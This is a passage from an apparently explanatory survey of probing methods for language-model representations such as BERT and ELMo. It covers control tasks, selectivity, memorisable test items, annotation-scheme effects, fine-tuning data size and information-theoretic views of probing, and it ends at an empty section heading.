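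A more direct approach is to compare annotation schemes. Universal Dependencies (UD) attaches function words such as "on" to content words such as "Sunday", while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) usually does the reverse. Kulmizev and colleagues compared the two in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020). According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, their probes on BERT and ELMo scored higher with UD than with SUD in most languages.

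This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' example, where BERT's tree put "on" above "Sunday", as SUD would, but a single phrase is weak evidence and the methods differ. A probe learns whichever scheme its training labels follow, so a higher score for UD shows that UD trees are easier to recover from the vectors. This could be because BERT organises sentences in a similar way, or because UD trees have shapes that are easier to predict from any vectors. Perturbed masking uses no labels except the root and builds its tree from the largest impacts. A preposition may strongly affect the prediction of the noun after it, whichever scheme is closer to BERT's vectors.

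## How much of a score comes from the probe and its data

A probe score such as 87.8, Belinkov's example, means little by itself. The probe's size, its training examples, the test set and the linguistic theory behind the labels can all change the score, sometimes by more than the differences researchers want to interpret.

### Baselines

One baseline gives each word the label it had most often in the training data, so it tags "thanks" the same way in every sentence. This is a stricter baseline than predicting the most common label for every word. Some studies also report an upper limit, such as human accuracy or the best published score on the task.

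*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probed recurrent networks for parts of speech (45 tags) and supertags (1,327 tags) on the same news text. A supertag describes how a word combines with the words around it. A transitive verb's supertag, for example, calls for a noun phrase on each side. Giving each word its most frequent tag, regardless of context, scored 89.9% on parts of speech and 71.6% on supertags. A score of 87.8% would therefore be worse than this baseline on parts of speech but 16 points better on supertags.

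Zhang and Bowman also compared trained networks with untrained ones, and varied how much labelled text the probe learned from. These are the part-of-speech scores for the first recurrent layer:

| Probe's training sentences | Most frequent tag | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

Training the network seems to add only 3 points when the probe is trained on all the data, but it adds 20 when the probe is trained on 1% of the data. With that 1%, the untrained network scores below the rule.

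Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that an untrained network still mixes neighbouring words into each vector in a random but fixed way, so a probe with enough labelled text can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a single vector, and the untrained network did better than every trained one. The trained networks still did better at tagging, so Zhang and Bowman concluded that these networks' vectors contain syntactic information beyond the identity of the neighbouring words.

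The amount of data used to train the probe can even reverse which of two networks scores higher. One network was trained to reproduce 5 million sentences. When the probe used all its training data, this network's first layer scored 92.1% on parts of speech, below the untrained network's 93.7%. With 1% of the data, it scored 81.1%, well above the untrained network's 74.5%. A paper's conclusion about whether learning to copy sentences teaches a network anything about parts of speech could therefore depend on which of these results it reports.

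In the untrained network, the first recurrent layer scored 93.7% and the second 90.5%. Part of the advantage that layer studies find for low layers in recurrent networks may therefore come from the architecture rather than from training. BERT has a different architecture, so these scores don't show how large the effect is in BERT.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, replaced the labels instead of replacing the model with a random network. In their control task for parts of speech, each word type gets one random tag and keeps it in every sentence. For example, "thanks" might always be tagged as a preposition and "editor" as a determiner. They drew the random tags from the distribution of the real ones, so the control task and the real task have similar label frequencies.

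Grammar is no help with such labels. The probe has to recognise the word from its vector and recall the tag that goes with it. It can only guess at words that did not occur in its training data, so the highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that did occur there, plus some lucky guesses. Selectivity is then

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

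A second control task covers dependency links, where the probe has to pick out each word's parent in the sentence. Each word type randomly gets one of three rules, which makes its parent the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last word.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first recurrent layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe in the table is the word-pair equivalent of a linear probe. It scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a matrix of weights, then by the other word's vector.

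| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency link | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency link | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the large hidden-layer probe beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on the control task, which uses arbitrary labels. Its small lead on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity. On dependency links, the hidden-layer probe does slightly better with arbitrary labels than with real ones. However, the control score measures how much a probe can memorise, and a probe may memorise less when the labels follow a pattern that is easier to learn, so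 this result doesn't prove that it memorised the real task.

Dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's values to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time, but it did not reliably make the hidden-layer probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer or penalising large weights could do so with little loss of accuracy, although the right setting was hard to find. The number of parameters is an imperfect guide to how well a probe does on the control task. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 components, so the probe with 10 hidden units has about 10,700 parameters and the linear probe about 46,000, yet the smaller probe did better on that task.

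The hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the treebank labels it singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe found signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself. But the hidden-layer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns, and the most accurate probes for dependency links had hidden layers even after tuning for selectivity. A researcher who only accepts highly selective probes may miss information that a linear or bilinear probe can't extract.

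### The accurate layer and the selective layer

Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to compare layers. These are the results of the linear probe for parts of speech, with the control scores worked out from the other two columns:

| Vectors | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
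| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 is more accurate, as Liu and colleagues had also found, but layer 2 is more selective. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is a strong clue to part of speech and is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word embeddings. Layer 1's 0.6-point lead in accuracy might therefore come from word identity alone. Layer 2 beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but by 10.8 in selectivity.

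Layer 2's higher selectivity does not show that it represents parts of speech better. A layer that lost some information about word identity but kept everything else would have a lower control score, and so higher selectivity, without representing parts of speech any better. Hewitt and Liang leave the question open. The reversal also depends on the task. For dependency links, the bilinear probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (89.7 against 84.5) and very slightly more selective (6.7 against 6.2).

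All of these figures are for ELMo. They show what can happen when researchers compare layers, but they can't be used to correct any particular score for BERT. Belinkov adds that control tasks are best suited to properties of words. It is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence, such as the tense of the main verb. Most test sentences never occur in the training data, so the test would not reveal whether a probe had memorised random labels for sentences.

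*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic objection, that the probe may not be the only thing responsible for a control score. Its method prompts the language model for the label instead of training a separate classifier on the vectors, and other tests in the study indicated that the method learns little of the task by itself. Yet it reached 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared. Hewitt and Liang's own results support the objection, since the same linear probe scored from 65.2 to 75.7 on the control task depending on which vectors it received. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task, which gives a word such as "love" the same label whether it is used as a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reuses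 the control task's data to test a different measure.

Researchers still use control tasks, and have adapted them to other kinds of shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from the step-by-step reasoning of newer language models, to predict whether patching a state into the model will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Selectivity is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's, where an AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The average selectivity for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.284 with the shuffled-label control.

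### Neighbouring words inside a vector

*Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) challenged a common argument for probing one word at a time, which is that a probe cannot compute anything complicated from a single vector, so the model must have computed it. The paper repeated Zhang and Bowman's neighbouring-word test on BERT-base, using a probe with 64 hidden units and an output vocabulary of 8,282 words.

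The probe predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time from a word's layer-3 vector, and the previous word 51.2% of the time from its layer-2 vector. Accuracy was at most 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three away. At layer 0, where the vectors contain no information about the particular neighbours, the scores were between 6% and 12%. ELMo's best scores for the immediate neighbours were about 44%.

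Suppose the vector for "thanks" encodes that "papers" comes before it and "her" after it. A probe could learn from labelled examples that a word between a plural noun and a possessive is often a verb. It could then label "thanks" correctly using grammar it learned in training, with only the neighbouring words coming from BERT. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this explanation the context-only hypothesis, and argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in vectors should be able to rule it out.

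The usual baselines can't show whether BERT encodes a linguistic property or the probe learns to infer it from information about neighbouring words. Static embeddings contain no information about those words, and control tasks only test how well the probe can memorize. An untrained network does pass on information about neighbouring words, but a trained one might score higher only because it stores that information in a form the probe can use more easily.

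Kunz and Kuhlmann draw a more sceptical conclusion than Zhang and Bowman from the same kind of test. Zhang and Bowman's result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because if only the exact identity of the neighbours mattered, the untrained networks should have been best at tagging. Their result does not exclude a version in which trained vectors keep fewer exact words but more of what is useful about them. For example, the test counts "thank" as an error when the neighbour is "thanks", although either would help a tagger almost equally. But a vector that records only that the previous word was some plural noun already contains grammatical information. The disagreement is then largely about what should count as linguistic structure, and Kunz and Kuhlmann note that nobody has clearly defined the difference between learning a task and extracting the answer.

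They also suggest another reading of the pipeline claim, in which tagging could come before parsing only because it needs less context. Tagging mostly needs a word's immediate neighbours, which are easiest to recover from BERT's layers 2 and 3. Parsing also needs more distant words, which are easiest to recover from layers 5 and 6. This fits Slobodkin and colleagues' finding that examples with longer contexts have a higher expected layer.

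### Repeated test items

Memorisation only helps a probe if the test resembles the training data. For example, if "Google" is labelled as an organisation in both, a probe that recognises the word can give the right label without using context. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets from the edge-probing studies by Tenney et al. and Liu et al. They calculated that such exact memorisation could solve 97% of the part-of-speech items from the Wall Street Journal, 87% of the named-entity items in one dataset and 32% of the semantic-role items, but only 3% of the items about relations such as cause and effect.

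They define these as test items that occur in the training data with only one label. The 97% seems too high for that definition, because Zhang and Bowman's most-frequent-tag rule got only 89.9% on text from the same corpus. The count may also include words that appeared with several tags, including the correct one. Either way, remembering the word is not enough to label the items left after filtering.

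The study then removed the memorisable items from the test sets and compared the last layer of BERT-base with that of a copy with random weights. The table shows the accuracy of a probe with a hidden layer before and after the removal. The "before" figures are calculated from the percentage drops the study reports.

| Dataset | BERT | Random BERT | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Wall Street Journal) | 97.1 → 84.3 | 82.9 → 48.8 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
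| Named entities (CoNLL 2003) | 96.9 → 86.6 | 85.0 → 57.3 | 11.9 | 29.3 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 84.6 → 80.3 | 59.8 → 51.1 | 24.8 | 29.2 |
| Whether two words are linked (Wall Street Journal) | 90.1 → 86.7 | 82.2 → 80.1 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

Filtering lowered the scores of random encoders more than those of trained encoders in 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biases in the data largely explain why trained and random encoders had looked so similar, and that a simple probe can distinguish the two once the biases are removed.

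The gap widened partly because the filter removes items the probe could get right by memorization, and a probe on random vectors has little else to rely on. The scores after filtering are therefore more informative than the change in the gap. On words whose tag the probe could not recall, it scored 84.3% with BERT's vectors and 48.8% with random vectors, a difference that is hard to explain by the probe alone.

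The last row is different, and the contrast is sharper with a linear probe. After filtering, that probe detected dependency links with 64.5% accuracy on BERT and 63.1% on random BERT. The probe's input may explain why these scores are so close. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the vectors of the two words, and a linear probe on an average can only add up a separate score for each word, so it can't check whether the two words go together. The result is therefore weak evidence that BERT's last layer contains hardly any linear information about links. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which measures the distance between two vectors, recovered about 80% of the links from the middle layers.

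### The theory behind the labels

Even clean test data reflect a particular theory of language. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) compared three systems of semantic roles on the same English sentences. PropBank uses a few numbered roles, which stay fairly consistent across verbs. VerbNet has about 30 general roles, such as agent and recipient, and sorts verbs into classes. FrameNet defines roles for particular types of situation, such as buyer and seller in a purchase.

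They used multilingual BERT and an edge probe that learns one set of layer weights for the verb and another for the participant. The last two columns give the centre of gravity, which is the average layer number weighted by those weights.

| System | Labels in the data | Accuracy | Layer for the verb | Layer for the participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 5.47 | 6.11 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 4.28 | 6.05 |
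| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 4.36 | 6.16 |

The layers for the participant hardly differ. For the verb, though, PropBank comes just above part-of-speech tagging, which had a centre of gravity of 5.29, while VerbNet and FrameNet come about a layer below it. A study of the verb's vector could therefore report that semantic roles come after parts of speech or before them, depending on the annotation. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's explanation is that PropBank roles are closer to syntax, while VerbNet and FrameNet roles depend on the group a verb belongs to. For those two, the probe therefore draws on the lower layers, where information about individual words is easiest to read.

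The German results support this explanation. In German, the verb-side values for all three systems were between 5.13 and 5.24. The German PropBank labels came from FrameNet annotations, and their numbering is consistent only within a FrameNet situation. So two datasets called "PropBank" can give different layer profiles.

One known weakness of the centre of gravity is that it ignores vector length, but this matters less here because the English comparison uses the same vectors for all three systems. Niu and colleagues' results on random seeds are a greater concern for differences of a fraction of a layer, but the English gap is larger than that.

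### How long somebody fine-tuned the model

Probes on fine-tuned versions of BERT add one more set of data to keep track of. Researchers often compare probe scores before and after fine-tuning to find out what a task teaches BERT or makes it forget. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, pointed out that the tasks in such comparisons differ enormously in size. They fine-tuned BERT-base on full datasets and on smaller samples, then trained a linear probe to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had swapped places. On the last layer of the original BERT, the probe was 83.2% accurate. The table shows the change in points after fine-tuning:

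| Fine-tuning task | Full size | Full data | 7,000 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −3.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −3.1 |
| Is a review positive? | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.2 |
| Is a sentence acceptable? | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +4.9 |

On the full datasets, training BERT to compare questions lowered the probe's score for word order five times as much as training it to classify reviews. With 7,000 examples for each task, the drops were within a point of each other. Most of the change was in the upper layers. At layer 2, training on all the question pairs changed the score by only 1.9 points.

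A larger dataset also means more updates to BERT's parameters. When Mehrafarin and colleagues kept the number of updates equal, the probe scored 73.3% after fine-tuning on all the question pairs and 73.2% after fine-tuning on 7,000 of them. The length of training seems to matter more than the variety of the examples. The task also matters. Fine-tuning on acceptability judgments raised the score at every dataset size, which makes sense because swapping two words often makes a sentence unacceptable.

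### Reversing the probe

Many of these problems arise because properties occur together. A probe that predicts "noun" may be detecting the word's part of speech, the particular word, or its position in the sentence. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction and predicts the model's vector from a description of the word.

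For BERT-base, the description has two parts. The syntactic part contains the word's part of speech, its dependency label, its depth in the tree, the depth of the whole tree, the word's position and the length of the sentence. The lexical part is a static embedding of the word. The probe is a ridge regression, which predicts each component of the vector as a weighted sum of the features and penalises large weights. Shen and colleagues fitted it on about 180,000 word pieces from audiobook transcripts, keeping a fifth of the data for testing, and measured the share of the variation in BERT's vectors that it failed to predict:

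$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2.$$

Here $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of squared deviations from the mean. The contribution of a group of features is measured as the increase in unexplained variance when the probe is refitted without that group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unexplained variance is 0.50 with all features, 0.54 without syntax, 0.65 without the lexical features and 0.95 without either. Syntax explains 0.04 that the lexical features can't, and the lexical features explain 0.15 that syntax can't. Removing both raises the unexplained variance by 0.45, which is 0.26 more than the two separate increases combined. Either group could explain that 0.26. An ordinary part-of-speech probe can use this shared information, so its score doesn't show how much of it there is.

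In BERT, removing either the lexical features or syntax raised the unexplained variance, though removing the lexical features raised it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that correlations with word identity don't fully explain why probes can decode syntax. Their analysis goes further than a control task, which measures how well a probe could memorise words but not whether anything remains after accounting for word identity.

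The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the design allows. The syntactic group includes the word's position and the sentence length, and BERT adds a position vector to every input piece. Some of the loss after removing "syntax" may therefore come from removing information about position. The lexical group is only a static embedding, so differences in meaning between two uses of the same word could count as syntax if the part of speech also differs. Shen and colleagues warn that the size and richness of each group affect the ranking.

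Their experiments on speech models show that an ordinary probe and an encoding probe can give very different results for the same layers. In a model fine-tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers with above-baseline accuracy. But removing the phonetic features from the encoding probe's inputs hardly affected its reconstruction of those layers, while removing the speaker's identity left almost all of the variation unexplained. Information can therefore be decodable even if it accounts for very little of the variation in the vectors. Such information could still have a large effect on the model's output, which the encoding probe does not test because it only measures associations.

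### Conflicts settled and conflicts created

These controls largely settle the dispute about untrained networks. Probes on untrained networks had scored nearly as well as probes on trained ones, which suggested that the probes were learning the tasks by themselves. For tagging, the scores were close only when the probe had a large training set and was tested on words it had already seen. With less training data or unseen words, the trained networks score clearly higher. Some disagreements about where BERT encodes semantic roles, or about what fine-tuning destroys, may also come from comparing different annotation systems or datasets of very different sizes.

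But studies conflict on whether training a probe on fewer examples is a good way to restrict it. Hewitt and Liang found that fewer examples made part-of-speech probes more selective, and Zhang and Bowman found that they made the advantage of trained networks over untrained ones clearer. Kunz and Kuhlmann expected the same in BERT, reasoning that if layer 6 encodes syntax, its lead over layer 0 should grow as the probe gets fewer examples. Instead, layer 0 was ahead with up to 1,024 examples when the probe had to name the type of a dependency, and with up to 512 when it had to decide whether two words were linked. Layer 6 was ahead only with more data. Kunz and Kuhlmann think that a probe learns simple clues first, such as "the" being a determiner, and that these are easiest to find in layer 0, where the words themselves are clearest.

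The results are compatible because "few" referred to different amounts of data. One percent of Zhang and Bowman's training text is about 9,500 words, and with that much data their language model's first recurrent layer scored 5 points higher than its input embeddings. Kunz and Kuhlmann's reversal happened at about a tenth of that amount, on different tasks. Either layer can therefore seem better with "few examples" unless the researcher says how many.

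Vector length also matters at this scale. ELMo's input embeddings have half as many components as its recurrent layers, and they did worse than layer 1 at every training size. But when Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the doubled vectors beat layer 1 with up to about 2,000 training examples. They recommend plotting accuracy over a range of restrictions instead of choosing one restricted probe.

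## What information theory says a probe can measure

Researchers who use control tasks or small training sets assume that a probe should be limited, because an unlimited one could learn the task by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. The same argument leads to the stranger conclusion that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence BERT reads.

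### The best probe gives the best estimate

Let $T$ be a word's label and $R$ its vector. The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone has seen the vector. With 16 equally common parts of speech it would be 4 bits. In the English data that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues used, some tags are much more common than others, and it is 3.61 bits. Mutual information is the uncertainty that the vector removes:

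$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

Nobody can compute $H(T\mid R)$ directly, because that would require the true probability of every label given every vector. A probe supplies estimated probabilities $q$ in place of the true ones $p$. Its average loss in bits, the cross-entropy, is

$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T\mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, so the probe's loss is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty, and

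$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

The best English probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about parts of speech. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would have given a lower bound of 3.11 bits, which is also correct but further from the true mutual information. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, deliberately weakening a probe only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues therefore reject the question of whether a probe has found linguistic structure or just learned the task, because there is no difference between the two in their framework.

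### Why BERT cannot contain more syntax than the sentence

Processing can't add information about a label, which is the data processing inequality that also applied to Alain and Bengio's image classifier. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ alone, so $I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \le I(T;S)$. Now suppose that no two sentences ever get the same vectors. Then a function $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$ exists that recovers the sentence from the vectors, and the inequality also holds in the other direction:

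$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

The two quantities are therefore equal. This makes "Does BERT encode syntax?" a trivial question, because BERT encodes as much syntax as the text does, and no experiment is needed to show it. The same holds for every layer, and even for a BERT with random weights, as long as the vectors still identify the sentence.

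The inequality is a theorem, and a frozen BERT always gives the same vectors for the same input, which leaves two premises to test.

One assumption is that no two sentences produce the same vector. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that a shared vector is infinitely unlikely, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. They set aside the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision, but this matters little. A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits, and choosing one of 30,000 word pieces takes about 15, so there are more possible vectors than there are sentences of up to about 1,600 pieces. But this doesn't guarantee that a model uses different vectors for different sentences, since it could give every sentence the same one. The uncased version of BERT converts capitals to lower case before it computes anything,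 so it can't distinguish "Turkey" from "turkey" in otherwise identical sentences. Such losses would mean that the vectors hold slightly less information than the sentence instead of exactly as much, which is a minor change to the result.

The premise also implies that a single vector, such as the one for "thanks", should be enough to recover the whole sentence around it. Kunz and Kuhlmann's probe on BERT-base could rarely identify even a word three positions away. This doesn't refute the premise, since a much larger probe with much more data might do better, but it shows that even if a vector contains the whole sentence, researchers may not be able to extract it.

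The other premise, that "how much a vector encodes" means mutual information, is the weak one. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information sets no limit on the computation needed to recover the topic, even if that includes breaking the encryption. A system that assigned each sentence a unique whole number would also match BERT on this measure. Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that the purpose of probing is not to estimate mutual information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues take a similar position. They say that searching for syntax in BERT is nonsensical under their own definition, and they recommend that researchers develop a rigorous definition of ease of extraction instead.

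### BERT's gain over the word alone

To put their estimates in context, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues introduced control functions. A control task changes the labels, while a control function $c$ changes the vector, keeping only what the researcher considers trivial. Theirs keep the identity of the word and discard its context. The gain is the information that this step loses:

$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R).$$

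They tried two versions. One replaces BERT's vector with a static embedding from fastText. The other, called one-hot, gives each word a vector of its own that the probe learns during training. They compared both with multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks of various sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. The table gives the gains as percentages of $H(T)$:

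| Language | Training words | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over one-hot | Dependency label, over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −2.0 | 14.0 | 3.1 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| English | 203,762 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −2.0 | 17.1 | 2.2 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.8 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 8.8 | 27.0 | 8.7 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 6.5 |
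| Tamil | 6,329 | −3.5 | 31.4 | 1.6 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.1 | 18.6 | 6.2 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −4.2 | 17.1 | 1.2 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages for parts of speech, and in all eleven for dependency labels, though by 12.2% at most. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues conclude that most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, so the task reveals little about BERT. With perfect probes, BERT's gain over fastText would measure only how much information a sentence adds about a word's label beyond the word itself, which is a property of the language rather than of BERT.

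The negative gains in the table show that these probes are not perfect. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector determines the word. A negative estimate means that the probe on BERT was further from the true probabilities than the probe on fastText was. The estimated gain is also a difference between two lower bounds, so it can be too high or too low, even if each probe is the best available.

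The two static controls, fastText and one-hot, both give different words different vectors, so in theory they contain the same information about a label. Yet in Tamil, the probe's remaining uncertainty about the label was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with one-hot. The whole difference must come from how easily the probe could learn from each type of vector with about 6,300 words of training data. The experiments were meant to measure the amount of information, but they also measured this ease of learning.

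The percentages also depend on the denominator. In English, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty about dependency labels and BERT left 0.45. The difference of 0.55 bits is 12.2% of the initial uncertainty, but 55% of the uncertainty fastText left. For parts of speech, the same change of denominator turns 4.4% into 41%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a similar correction for properties with continuous values. It sets a floor at what some already known information predicts and a ceiling at what the full input determines, then divides the vectors' improvement over the floor by the distance between the two.

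### Simple probes or accurate ones

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues grant that simple probes are justified if the purpose is to reveal how a model organises information, since a simple probe may show whether later parts of a system could easily use a property. But they object to crude measures of simplicity, such as the number of layers in a probe, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any function if the layer is large enough.

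Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation. Selectivity, which subtracts accuracy on random labels, favours probes that are bad at memorising, but speakers of a language memorise a great deal, starting with its words. They also dispute Hewitt and Liang's explanation of why a hidden-layer probe often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang blamed the probe's flexibility, while Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reply that a more accurate probe makes fewer such mistakes overall. That is true by definition, but the two probes Hewitt and Liang compared were almost equally accurate, so the reply doesn't settle which one represented ELMo more faithfully.

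Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They rearranged the equation for the probe's loss:

$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

A low loss can come from a large $I(T;R)$, which means that the vectors are informative, or from a small divergence, which means that the probe has learned the task well. Hewitt and Liang's distinction is therefore valid. Subtracting the real loss from the loss on a control task gives

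$$I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,q_c) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \text{constant},$$

where $c$ marks the control task. If the probe is equally far from the truth on both tasks, the divergences cancel and the mutual information is left. A control function has an error of the same form. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two controls are equivalent apart from terms that depend only on the randomisation and the label frequencies.

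This holds for idealised controls. The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the vectors, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task the label depends on the word, which can be recovered from the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* questions the same assumption. The derivation also assumes that a control function removes all information about the label, but the fastText control keeps the word's identity.

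Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment gives weaker evidence that selectivity and gain agree than their summary suggests. They trained more than 10,000 configurations of probes for parts of speech on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, and ranked them by each criterion. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, respectively. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single control, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But a researcher who chose a probe by one criterion could easily have rejected it by the other. Both criteria did support the same rules of thumb, that smaller probes are usually better and that a light penalty on large weights helps.

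### Information that a limited probe can use

If mutual information allows too much work, one remedy is to limit the work. Xu and colleagues did this in 2020 with a theory of usable information, which Hewitt and colleagues applied to probing. The researcher first chooses a family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, for example all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest loss that any member of the family can reach:

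$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](T)\right],$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R).$$

$\mathcal{V}$-information equals ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. If $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer applies, and computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message creates usable information for a reader who can only fit linear probes. BERT can likewise create usable information about syntax, so asking what it contributes is no longer trivial.

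This also settles part of the dispute over complexity. Within the chosen family, the best-performing probe is still the right one, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues said. Choosing the family is a separate decision, which Hewitt and colleagues treat as a hypothesis about the form in which a model stores a property. They deliberately don't recommend a particular family. Studies that use different families can get different numbers without contradicting each other, because "BERT encodes parts of speech linearly" and "BERT encodes parts of speech" are different claims.

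Limited probes bring a new problem with baselines. Imagine vectors that record the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "thanks", and nothing for "the" or "editor". They hold just what word identity can't supply, but a probe on them scores below a probe on static embeddings, because most words are unambiguous. Subtracting one score from the other gives a negative result for a useful representation. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline $B$ to both probes:

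$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}]).$$

The first probe receives the baseline joined to the model's vector, and the second receives the baseline joined to zeros, so the model's vector only has to add what the baseline lacks. The true value can't be negative if the family includes probes that ignore the extra input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had trained one probe on BERT and another on fastText alone. In theory, this is equivalent when the probes are perfect, but BERT's probe had to recover each word from its contextual vector.

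Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on RoBERTa, with the input embeddings as the baseline. Subtracting baseline performance from probe performance suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. With conditional probing, the information not already in the input embeddings lasted much deeper into the network, so most of what faded was information the embeddings already contained. The differences between layers also shrank for dependency labels, but the results didn't change for named entities and sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues did not test BERT, but their result is a reason for caution about any study that places parts of speech in low layers because accuracy declines above them.

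### Counting the bits

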